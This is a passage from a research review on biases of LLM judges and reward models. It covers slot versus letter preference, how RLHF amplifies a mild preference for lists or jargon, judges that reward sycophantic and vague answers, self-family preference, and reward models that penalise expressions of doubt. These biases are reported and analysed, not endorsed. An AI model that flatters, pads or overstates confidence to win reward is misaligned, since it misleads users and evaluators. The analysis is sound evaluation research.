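| Llama-3-Instruct 70B | 78.0% | 76.5% |

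The two smallest Qwen judges lean heavily towards the second slot and the two largest towards the first, although all six have a causal mask and the same kind of position encoding. Larger models usually have more layers, so the trend loosely fits the prediction that deeper models favour early text. But the 4B judge leans towards the second slot more than the 1.8B judge does, and Llama-3 70B hardly leans at all. Architecture makes a slot preference possible, but what a model has learned must help determine which slot it prefers and how strongly.

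PINE does not change this conclusion. It removes the position information that a biased judge needs, which would prevent the bias whatever its origin, so its success does not show what caused the bias. The experiment also offers no comparison with base models, because all its judges were chat or instruction-tuned models.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report large accuracy gains from PINE, but their baseline is odd. On reasoning problems, Llama-3 70B scored 87.8% with the correct answer first and 80.3% with it second, so it should score about 84% with the answers in random order. They report 78.9% for random order and compare PINE's 87.6% with that figure.

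### A slot or a letter?

The mask and the position encodings concern where an answer appears, but a judge might also prefer the letter "A", whichever answer it labels. That preference could come from any training text with lettered options, such as exam questions in which "A" is more often correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a preference for "A" in multiple-choice tests as an example of position bias, but a preference for the letter itself would look the same.

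Since a swap test leaves the letters in place, researchers have to vary them independently to tell the two preferences apart. Let q stand for how much better answer X is than answer Y, s for the judge's pull towards the first slot, and l for its pull towards the letter "A". If the pulls simply add up, the four possible prompts give these log-odds:

| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Log-odds that X wins |
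|---|---|---|
| X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | q + s + l |
| X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | q + s − l |
| Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | q − s − l |
| Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | q − s + l |

The swap test uses only the two prompts in which "A" comes first, and the difference in log-odds between them is 2(s + l), where s is the judge's bias toward the first slot and l is its bias toward the letter "A". A judge with s = 0.6 and l = 0.2 therefore gives the same result as one with s = 0.2 and l = 0.6. But if two equally good answers are relabelled so that X comes first with the letter "B", the first judge has log-odds of 0.4 in favour of X and the second has 0.4 against. A judge with s = 0.5 and l = −0.5 would show no bias on the swap test, but slot and letter would affect its choices if the labels changed.

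Printing "B" before "A" is unusual and might itself confuse a judge. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with labels that have no natural order, such as two colours. None of the experiments described so far separates the effect of position from the effect of the label in this way, so the "position bias" they report may be partly a bias toward a particular letter or number.

### A reward for one answer at a time

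Ordinary RLHF does not directly reward a model for preferring an answer because of its position. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends on which answer won, not on which the annotator saw first. If the developers reversed the order in every record but kept the same winners, training would produce the same reward model.

An order effect in the labels can still teach the reward model a bias about style. Suppose annotators choose the second of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If the order is random, each answer wins half its comparisons on average, and the effect only adds noise. But if one model wrote the second answer in 80% of pairs, its answers win 53% of comparisons without being any better. The reward model can then learn to reward whatever distinguishes that model's writing, such as its length or formatting.

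Policy training has no obvious way to create a position preference either, because it also processes one answer at a time. Even DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, calculates the probability of each answer separately.

The one exception is when a user asks a chatbot which of two drafts is better, because the prompt then contains both drafts. The reward model processes them in order, along with a reply that recommends one. If annotators preferred replies that recommended the first draft, the reward model could learn this preference and pass it on to the chatbot. How much this matters depends on how many such prompts the training data contains.

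RLHF might change position bias as a side effect even without comparisons in the data, because it adjusts the same weights the model later uses as a judge. The lack of a direct reward makes it less plausible that RLHF causes position bias, but does not rule it out.

### Do human labels contain an order effect?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of human comparisons from Nvidia. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair and rounded the result, so a pair could still end up undecided when annotators disagreed.

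Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. With about 7,100 decided pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Response 2 won 53.3% of decided pairs, so the aggregate bias is 0.033, similar to the 0.038 that Norman and colleagues report for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or annotators may favour the answer they read last. The annotators also rated each response's helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for Response 1. This could reflect a real difference in quality, but reading order could also have affected the ratings, because the same people rated both responses in the same session. Most of the gap comes from pairs in which one response was only "slightly better", which fits either explanation.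 Showing some of the pairs again in reverse order would have distinguished between the two.

The researchers call the 5.1-point effect small compared with the 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues found for LLM judges. That comparison is unfair to the judges because Zheng and colleagues' figures come from swap tests, while the 5.1 points are the difference between two win rates, which can be small even if order decides many verdicts.

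A judge can learn an order effect from such labels if its training prompts contain both responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their data to train a judge that read a prompt listing Response 1 and Response 2, then wrote a justification followed by the name of the better response. To reduce position bias, they added a copy of each pair in reverse order with the label adjusted. Without these copies, a judge with no other basis for choosing could lower its training loss by picking Response 2 about 53% of the time.

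Human labels are a plausible source of position bias in specialised judges, but they don't explain much about general chat models, which mostly learn from rewards for single answers. Chat models' position bias can also be far larger than the bias in human labels, as Claude Haiku 4.5's was on the SummEval summaries. If the labels were the origin, something in training would have to amplify the bias a great deal.

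### Could training enlarge a small tilt?

One hypothesis is that preference training sharpens a model's output probabilities, meaning it makes them more extreme, which may turn a slight bias towards one position into a strong one.

Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.4 in log-odds towards the first slot. Given two equally good answers, it picks the first one 60% of the time. If training triples all its log-odds, the bias becomes 1.2 and the judge picks the first answer 77% of the time.

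But tripling also strengthens the judge's response to quality. The next table adds a pair in which answer X is better by 1 in log-odds. It assumes that the judge samples each verdict from its probabilities, so some verdicts change by chance.

| Pair | Log-odds | X wins when first | X wins when second | Different winner in the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers | original | 60% | 40% | 52% |
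| Equal answers | tripled | 77% | 23% | 64% |
| X is better | original | 80% | 65% | 41% |
| X is better | tripled | 99% | 86% | 15% |

Sharpening makes the judge less consistent when two answers are equally good, but much more consistent when one is better. So the flip rate would go down in a dataset with enough clear-cut pairs.

At temperature 0, uniform sharpening does not change the model's output, because the model always produces the most probable output and multiplying all log-odds by the same positive number does not change which one that is. Uniform sharpening therefore cannot explain the flip rates that Norman and colleagues measured at this setting. It could still affect AI feedback that records probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' method does. Tripling the log-odds, for example, would change a label of 0.6 to 0.77.

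### Models before and after fine-tuning

The best available evidence on RLHF and order effects comes from opinion surveys. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF. They took questions from a US opinion panel and changed them in ways known to influence people, such as adding a "don't know" option or making a neutral question leading. One of the five changes, tested on 271 questions, reversed the order of the answer options. Each model answered every version 50 times.

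The table shows the average shift from reversing the options. It includes Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF. The shifts are presumably in percentage points, since some of the paper's values exceed the 50 answers per question.

| Llama 2 size | Base | Instruction-tuned only (Solar) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 24.9 | – | −9.8 |
| 13B | 45.8 | – | −9.3 |
| 70B | 5.1 | −9.7 | −0.5 |

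At every size, the chat model shifts less than the base model, and the shift of −0.5 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sign also changes, but the paper's formula doesn't make clear whether a positive value means a preference for options at the top or the bottom. Solar's value is also negative, so a model can acquire a negative shift without RLHF. But Solar isn't an intermediate stage of Llama 2 chat, because its developers used different instruction data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

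These results are weak evidence against the idea that RLHF generally increases order effects. Opposite shifts on different questions can cancel out in an average. The letters stayed in place when the options moved, so the effect of an option's position again can't be separated from the effect of its letter. Choosing an opinion on a survey also differs from deciding which of two long answers is better.

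Tjuatja and colleagues found the opposite pattern for changes that people ignore, such as typing errors and scrambled letters. By their count, the chat models reacted more strongly than the base models in 23 of 29 comparisons, with effects 81% larger on average. The count probably includes some results twice, because two of the five tests used the same questions. Even so, a model can become less sensitive to wording changes that sway people and more sensitive to meaningless noise, so a change in one sensitivity doesn't reliably predict a change in the other.

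They also measured the spread of each model's answers, which is relevant to sharpening, but used it only to test whether a model reacts more to a change when it is less certain. They did not report whether the chat models were more certain than the base models.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) separates RLHF from instruction tuning but does not measure order effects. It tests three OpenAI models: the base model DaVinci, an instruction-tuned successor, and a third model that it describes as also having had RLHF. One test concerns the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure gain. A person who prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 will often switch when the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, even though the relative odds are the same. The score is how much more often a model picks the $3,000 option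 when it becomes certain. It was 0.00 for the base model, 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.67 for the model with RLHF.

In another test, the models had to decide whether an argument was logically valid. On invalid arguments, the effect of the conclusion's believability on their answers rose from 0.04 to 0.55 and then to 0.65, so most of the increase appeared with instruction tuning.

These results make it more plausible that training can strengthen a bias nobody meant to reward. But a base model that barely follows the question will also score near zero, because its choices have little to do with the options. And for the certainty test, the researchers combined results from every possible order of the options, which suited their purpose but averages out any preference for a position.

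In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether such biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

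Even the higher score indicates loose groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture as well as pretraining, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, which makes architecture a less likely explanation. However, none of the 12 models had gone through RLHF, and the 32 biases do not include an order effect. The study suggests that a judge's biases may originate before fine-tuning, but it does not show where position bias comes from.

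None of these studies compares the same judge before and after preference training, so the claim that RLHF causes position bias remains untested. A fairly simple test would use an open model family with both an instruction-tuned version and a later preference-trained one. The comparison would start from the instruction-tuned version because base models follow a judge's instructions poorly. Researchers would show both versions the same pairs of answers in both orders, vary the labels independently, and record the probabilities of the two verdicts. From these they could calculate how strongly quality and position affect each version's verdicts. Both effects should grow by the same factor if preference training only sharpens the probabilities, but the effect of position should grow faster if the training adds position bias.

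## Which writing styles does RLHF favour, and do LLM judges over-reward them?

RLHF can easily reward a style, because a list or a flattering opening is part of the answer that the reward model scores. It has no direct way to reward a position. Even a slight preference for a style in the labels can become a strong habit in the trained model. That alone does not make a judge biased, because people like some of these styles too. To find out whether judges over-reward them, researchers have to compare judges with people on the same pairs of answers.

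### How a mild preference becomes a habit

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 labelled pairs from the Skywork collection, a dataset for training reward models. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64.

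Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β · average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both averages run over the policy's own answers y. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

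where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the relation behind DPO, solved for the policy instead of the reward.

Suppose a model can answer either in prose or as a list, uses both equally often at the start, and gains 0.64 in reward from a list. Let p be the share of lists after training. A small increase in p raises the average reward at a rate of 0.64 and raises the penalty at a rate of β log(p / (1 − p)). Training therefore gains from more lists until the two rates are equal:

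p / (1 − p) = exp(0.64 / β)

With β = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 25, so the trained model writes lists 96% of the time. The next table varies β and the starting share. It also covers jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

| β | Lists, starting at 50% | Lists, starting at 10% | Jargon, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
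| 1 | 65.5% | 17% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 73% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99% | 85% |

At β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to produce either option reproduces the proportions in the labels. A smaller β exaggerates them, because the labels' odds of 1.9 to 1 become 1.9^(1/β) to 1 in the optimal policy. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both β and every reward gives the same policy, so a β of 0.2 on one team's reward scale may be equivalent to 0.02 on another's.

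The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned a bonus of exactly 0.64 for structure on every prompt, and that training reaches the optimum, although developers often stop earlier. Its most important assumption is that the structured answers won only because of their structure. If their writers also tended to know more, better content accounts for part of the 0.64, and a model would gain less by formatting the same content as a list.

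It is also unclear whose preference the 65.5% represents. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human, but the Skywork collection combines several datasets. These include HelpSteer2, whose answers people rated, and OffsetBias, whose training pairs Zhou, Huang and colleagues describe as constructed from response errors. In those pairs, the losing answer is presumably the one with the planted error, regardless of which answer an annotator would have preferred. The figure therefore mixes human preferences with the habits of the people or models that wrote the constructed pairs.

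Length is the best-known precedent. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that answer length correlates with the label in preference datasets. But long answers often contain more information, so this correlation has the same weakness as the 65.5% figure.

### Five exaggerated styles

To separate style from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the result to tone the feature down. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, so any other effects of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

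The five features are length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or praising them) and vagueness. In one jargon example, a plain remark that exercise helps with blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions all contain an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions are about research on language processing, where a reader can reasonably expect a specific answer.

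Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote became the human label. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these labels with the choices of three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. They measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, which is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree.

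The table shows the average skew of the reward models and how often people chose the exaggerated version. The last column shows how well the annotators agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3.

| Feature | Reward models | People | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
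| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | 74.1% |

The reward models do not over-reward structure. Both they and people choose the structured version about nine times in ten, and they disagree with people on only about 13% of pairs. The preference for structure is much stronger here than in the training data, probably because the training pairs differed in many other ways that also affected the choice. The appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for making an answer less structured. This is most likely a copying mistake in the paper, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the supposedly plain answers may have kept some of their structure.

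For length and jargon, however, people usually reject the exaggerated version, while the reward models choose the longer answer in more than half of pairs and the jargon version in almost half. On jargon, the models disagree with people in more than 50% of pairs. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 49% of the time. The reward models therefore show no sign of favouring jargon more often in the cases where people find it appropriate.

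The disagreement rate is less useful for length and sycophancy. Three people choosing at random between two answers would have an average agreement score of 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The annotators scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Their votes show an overall preference for shorter answers, but on any given pair, three different annotators could easily have reached the opposite majority. A judge with ordinary tastes would therefore often disagree with the majority label. This may explain why the reward models choose flattering answers about as often as people do, yet disagree with people's choices on 40.6% of pairs.

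LLM judges and people differ most in how often they choose the sycophantic answer. Judges do so in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. Judges also prefer vague answers more often than people do, and they disagree with people most often on length and vagueness.

The judges reward flattery, but the reward models do not. If the preference came from labels like those in the Skywork collection, the reward models should have it too. The experiment does not show whether RLHF is responsible, because the judges are chat models trained in several stages on unpublished data, and the comparison included no base versions. It does show directly that chat models reward flattery when they judge, which their flattering answers to users would not have established.

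Two features of the test may have affected the size of this gap. The judges were not told what makes one answer better than another, and a reader who values courtesy could defend choosing a reply that acknowledges the user's view. Bharadwaj and colleagues also do not say whether the judges saw each pair in both orders. If they saw only one order, position bias may have contributed. All three judges predate summer 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

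### When the labels and people's tastes disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the reward models' preferences to their training data. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlates at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The change of sign seems more important, because it means that people, on average, slightly disliked the features the models favoured.

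For example, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training data, which is a bonus of 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. On the rewritten pairs, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time, which would be a penalty of 1.33. A plausible reason for the difference is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with technical knowledge, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms instead of the knowledge.

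The earlier calculation would therefore be badly wrong for jargon. With β = 0.2, it predicts that a model will increase its use of jargon from 50% to 71% of answers, even though people reject jargon in four out of five pairs when they see it in isolation. Part of this contrast may come from the annotators, because crowdworkers judged the rewritten pairs as answers to short everyday questions, while GPT-4o had written the jargon for "a technically proficient audience".

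Length fits this explanation less well. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, length correlates with winning about as strongly in the training labels as in people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. If that is right, these labels would have done little to make the reward models favour length. The preference could instead come from the Gemma and Llama models that the reward models were built from, but testing this would require measuring the preference in those models before reward-model training.

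### Vague answers

For the vague version, GPT-4o was instructed to touch on a wide range of aspects without much detail on any of them. It was not instructed to use weakeners, so the results don't show how a judge treats those.

In one published example, two answers describe how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The specific answer discusses the move to models such as BERT and GPT and explains how to train them on dialogues containing ambiguities. The vague answer mentions data, technology, evaluation, applications and future prospects but says little about any of them. The human majority chose the specific answer, while the reward models scored the vague one higher.

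Reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of all such pairs, and their choices differed from people's more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. But the vague answer in the example, unlike the other version, also puts a label in front of each point, and the same reward models choose structured answers nine times in ten. The rewriting instructions required the two versions to be roughly the same length but did not require the same format. The difference in format could therefore explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

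The human labels have a weakness too. The questions required expertise, so three of the authors judged these pairs themselves. They agreed with each other more than the annotators did on any other feature, but they knew what the experiment was about. Independent experts might prefer a broad overview more often, especially if they had asked the question to get one.

This result can be reconciled with the tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which added detail made judges abandon correct verdicts. Their category of specific detail covers numbers and complex terminology, and a judge could be impressed by both precise figures and broad coverage, because either makes an answer look better informed without making it more correct.

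### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer. The winning answer stayed the same, so the feature appeared only in the losing one. They then continued training the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

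On average, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The averages conceal large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
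| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because the method treats the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though both used the same pairs. Correcting this would not change the direction of the results for structure and sycophancy, which both got slightly worse.

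This is probably because the new pairs train a reward model to penalise a feature without any information about how much people like it. This works for jargon, which the models over-rewarded. Their reward for structure was already about right, so reducing it moved the models away from people's preferences. Anyone who uses this method has to measure human preferences before choosing which features to correct.

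Training on the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together worked nearly as well as training against each feature separately. The skew on jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%. The skew on length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not try the method on LLM judges, which showed the largest bias towards flattery. They also did not train a policy with the corrected reward models to see whether its style changed.

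### Do judges favour length more than people do?

Two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how length affects LLM judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, while Mikhailov and colleagues found that 10 of 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between the two answers in each MT-Bench comparison with the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and most were below 0.005. They conclude that judges are much less sensitive to verbosity than in 2023, but limit this conclusion to the single prompt they used.

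A correlation between a judge's preferences and answer length cannot on its own show that the judge favours length more than humans do. If longer answers tend to be better, a perfect judge would show a positive correlation, and a judge with zero correlation might be biased against length. Norman and colleagues do not report the correlation for the human labels, so there is no human baseline to compare the judges with.

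The reported correlations are also suspiciously low. If a judge chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and all length differences were equally large, the correlation would be 0.2, about twenty times the highest reported value. The judges agree with people on 79–85% of the pairs in which people chose a winner, so if the judges' verdicts were unrelated to length, people's verdicts would almost have to be unrelated to it too. That is possible but surprising, given that people chose the longer answer 60% of the time in the other study.

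Chance alone would usually produce larger correlations than those reported. With 2,391 comparisons in two orders, the correlation between length and unrelated verdicts would typically be about 0.01 above or below zero. More than half of the reported values are 0.003 or less. The 21 judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but the pattern is a reason to check how the calculation combined the two orders.

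Suppose answer X is longer than answer Y, and a judge prefers X in both orders. When X comes first, the length difference is positive and the verdict is "first". When X comes second, the verdict is "second". If the researchers also reverse the sign of the length difference for the second order, both verdicts count as choices of the longer answer. If they don't, the two verdicts cancel out, and any judge that ignores order will have a correlation near zero, however strongly it favours long answers. Norman and colleagues do not say how they aligned the orders. Such a mismatch is only a conjecture, but it would explain the low correlations, and the individual verdicts they plan to release would show whether it occurred.

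Mikhailov and colleagues used a more informative measure, comparing how often judges and people chose the longer answer in the same pairs. They averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, a gap of 4.7 points. Excluding the three small models that often failed to give a usable verdict widens the gap to 6.5 points.

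Four judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Excess over people (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0103 | +11.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +9.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | +6.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +2.8 points |

GPT-4o-mini has both the highest correlation and the largest excess. Llama 3.3 70B has one of the lowest correlations but the second-largest excess, so anyone relying on the correlation alone would have underestimated its bias.

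The excess depends on how much the two answers differ in length. For overall quality, it is −0.2 points when the lengths differ by less than 25%, and +9.1 points when one answer is at least twice as long as the other. It also depends on the criterion the judge applies, and is largest for naturalness (+6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (+1.4 points).

Ties account for part of the gap between judges' and people's preference for longer answers. The human percentages apparently count a tie as half a choice for each answer. That would explain why people's preference for longer answers on safety is only 51.0%, since they called 94.6% of those comparisons ties. Judges declare far fewer ties than people. When people saw a tie and the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. In these cases, judges seem to use length as a tiebreaker, much as they use position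 when answers are of similar quality.

Noise in the human labels could also produce an excess. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and random mistakes pull people's choices towards 50%. If people's true preference for the longer answer were 64.9%, the same as the judges', an annotator who marked the wrong answer in 16% of pairs would lower the figure to 60.2%. This error rate is plausible, because the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would imply about the same rate if they all had the same taste and differed only through random mistakes. The annotators in the newer study had training and reviewers, so they may have made fewer mistakes.

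Noise cannot explain everything, because it should create the largest excess where people's preference for length is strongest. In Hindi, people chose the longer answer 77.0% of the time, and the judges chose it 2.8 points less often. In English, people chose it 53.9% of the time, and the judges chose it 7.5 points more often. Judges also differed when compared with the same human labels: in English, GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 points less often than people did, and GPT-4o-mini 14.5 points more often. A single figure for the length bias of LLM judges would therefore be misleading.

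The rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a bias, at least in reward models. People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Random mistakes could not have moved people's preference across 50%. People apparently like longer answers when the extra text adds something and dislike padding, a distinction the reward models did not make. The three LLM judges also disagreed with people on length more than on most other features, though noisy human labels inflate that disagreement.

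### Do judges prefer their own answers, or familiar ones?

A judge may also favour the style of its own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that prefers its own answers may write good ones. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge chose a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six judges from unrelated families. The subtraction also removes most of the effect of noisy human labels, because the labels are the same for all judges.

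In 9 of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective criteria. Judges did not consistently favour models that shared their name. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

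In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four families. No judge saw its own answers. Testing whether a judge supported its own family more than the others mostly measured answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. By that test, the Qwen judge had a large bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none.

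The better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge, for example by checking whether Qwen's answers get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. On this test, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers scored a pair as a tie if the winner changed when the order changed, which happened in 55.4% of pairs.

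One explanation for this kind of bias is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, even one it did not write, and a judge might favour the more predictable answer. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in answers from their own model family as to tokens in other answers. When they added this difference in probability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family membership fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

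This reduction does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because family and predictability are correlated and both could reflect something else that related models share, such as a preference for the same kinds of lists. Awuni and colleagues controlled for similarity of style, but their measure captures overall resemblance, not individual features such as lists or hedging. The remaining coefficient is also distinguishable from zero.

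Familiarity also does not fully explain why judges prefer one language over another. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the judges it tested favoured English answers over answers in other languages when the question was in English. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, less predictable answers were less likely to win, with a correlation of around −0.3 to −0.4. But at the same difference in predictability, this judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

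If familiarity does influence judges, RLHF could bias a model's verdicts without rewarding it for judging. RLHF makes certain styles more probable in the model's own answers, and the model might then favour those styles as a judge because they have become more familiar. The effect of format alone would probably be small. In the example with β = 0.2, training makes lists about 25 times as probable as prose, a difference of 3.2 in log probability for the whole answer. Spread over 100 tokens, this is 0.03 per token, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a difference of 0.69 per token between a judge's own family and the others. RLHF also changes many other word choices, which together could make a larger difference.

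## Why do RLHF-trained models state too little uncertainty?

Expressions of doubt are also a matter of style, but unlike lists or flattery, they indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Models trained with RLHF use them less often than their errors warrant, probably in part because reward models give low scores to answers that contain them. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers also raises confidence, even though it uses no human preferences.

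*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, a number it states, such as "80% sure", and its wording and behaviour, including hedges and refusals. These signs can indicate different levels of confidence, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

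### Fewer weakeners after RLHF

The main evidence on wording comes from models of 2022 and 2023. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine chat models on 284 multiple-choice questions, each with 49 different prompts. When not encouraged to express certainty or doubt, the models did so in only about 5% of answers. Averaged over the prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of certainty or both, 20% of answers contained a marker of certainty and 14% a marker of doubt. Answers with a marker of certainty were correct only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a marker of doubt and 25% for guessing.

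To find out where this came from, the researchers compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, except that the smallest chat model still used more weakeners. The Llama 2 chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the two steps, and it assumes that RLHF is the only relevant difference between two commercial models.

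Next, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open-source chatbot. They made 183 question-response pairs by matching questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses such as "I think it's", using 30 phrasings that language models often produce. The mean score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. At these mean scores, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement would beat a weakener 99.7% of the time and a strengthener 96% of the time, and a strengthener would beat a weakener 94% of the time. The responses apparently stopped before naming a city, so the gaps might be smaller for complete answers.

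These scores indicate that the reward model penalizes weakeners. If it rewarded strengtheners, it would score them above plain statements. A policy trained on such rewards scores highest by using no markers, which fits the 5% figure. When a prompt demands a marker, a strengthener lowers the reward less than a weakener does, which fits the reversal after RLHF.

An answer without weakeners sounds confident even if it has no strengtheners. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, but looked up about 90% of those with weakeners.

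### What the preference data can explain

If annotators dislike weakeners, their labels could have taught the reward model to do the same. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues counted markers in four datasets used to train it:

| Marker | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

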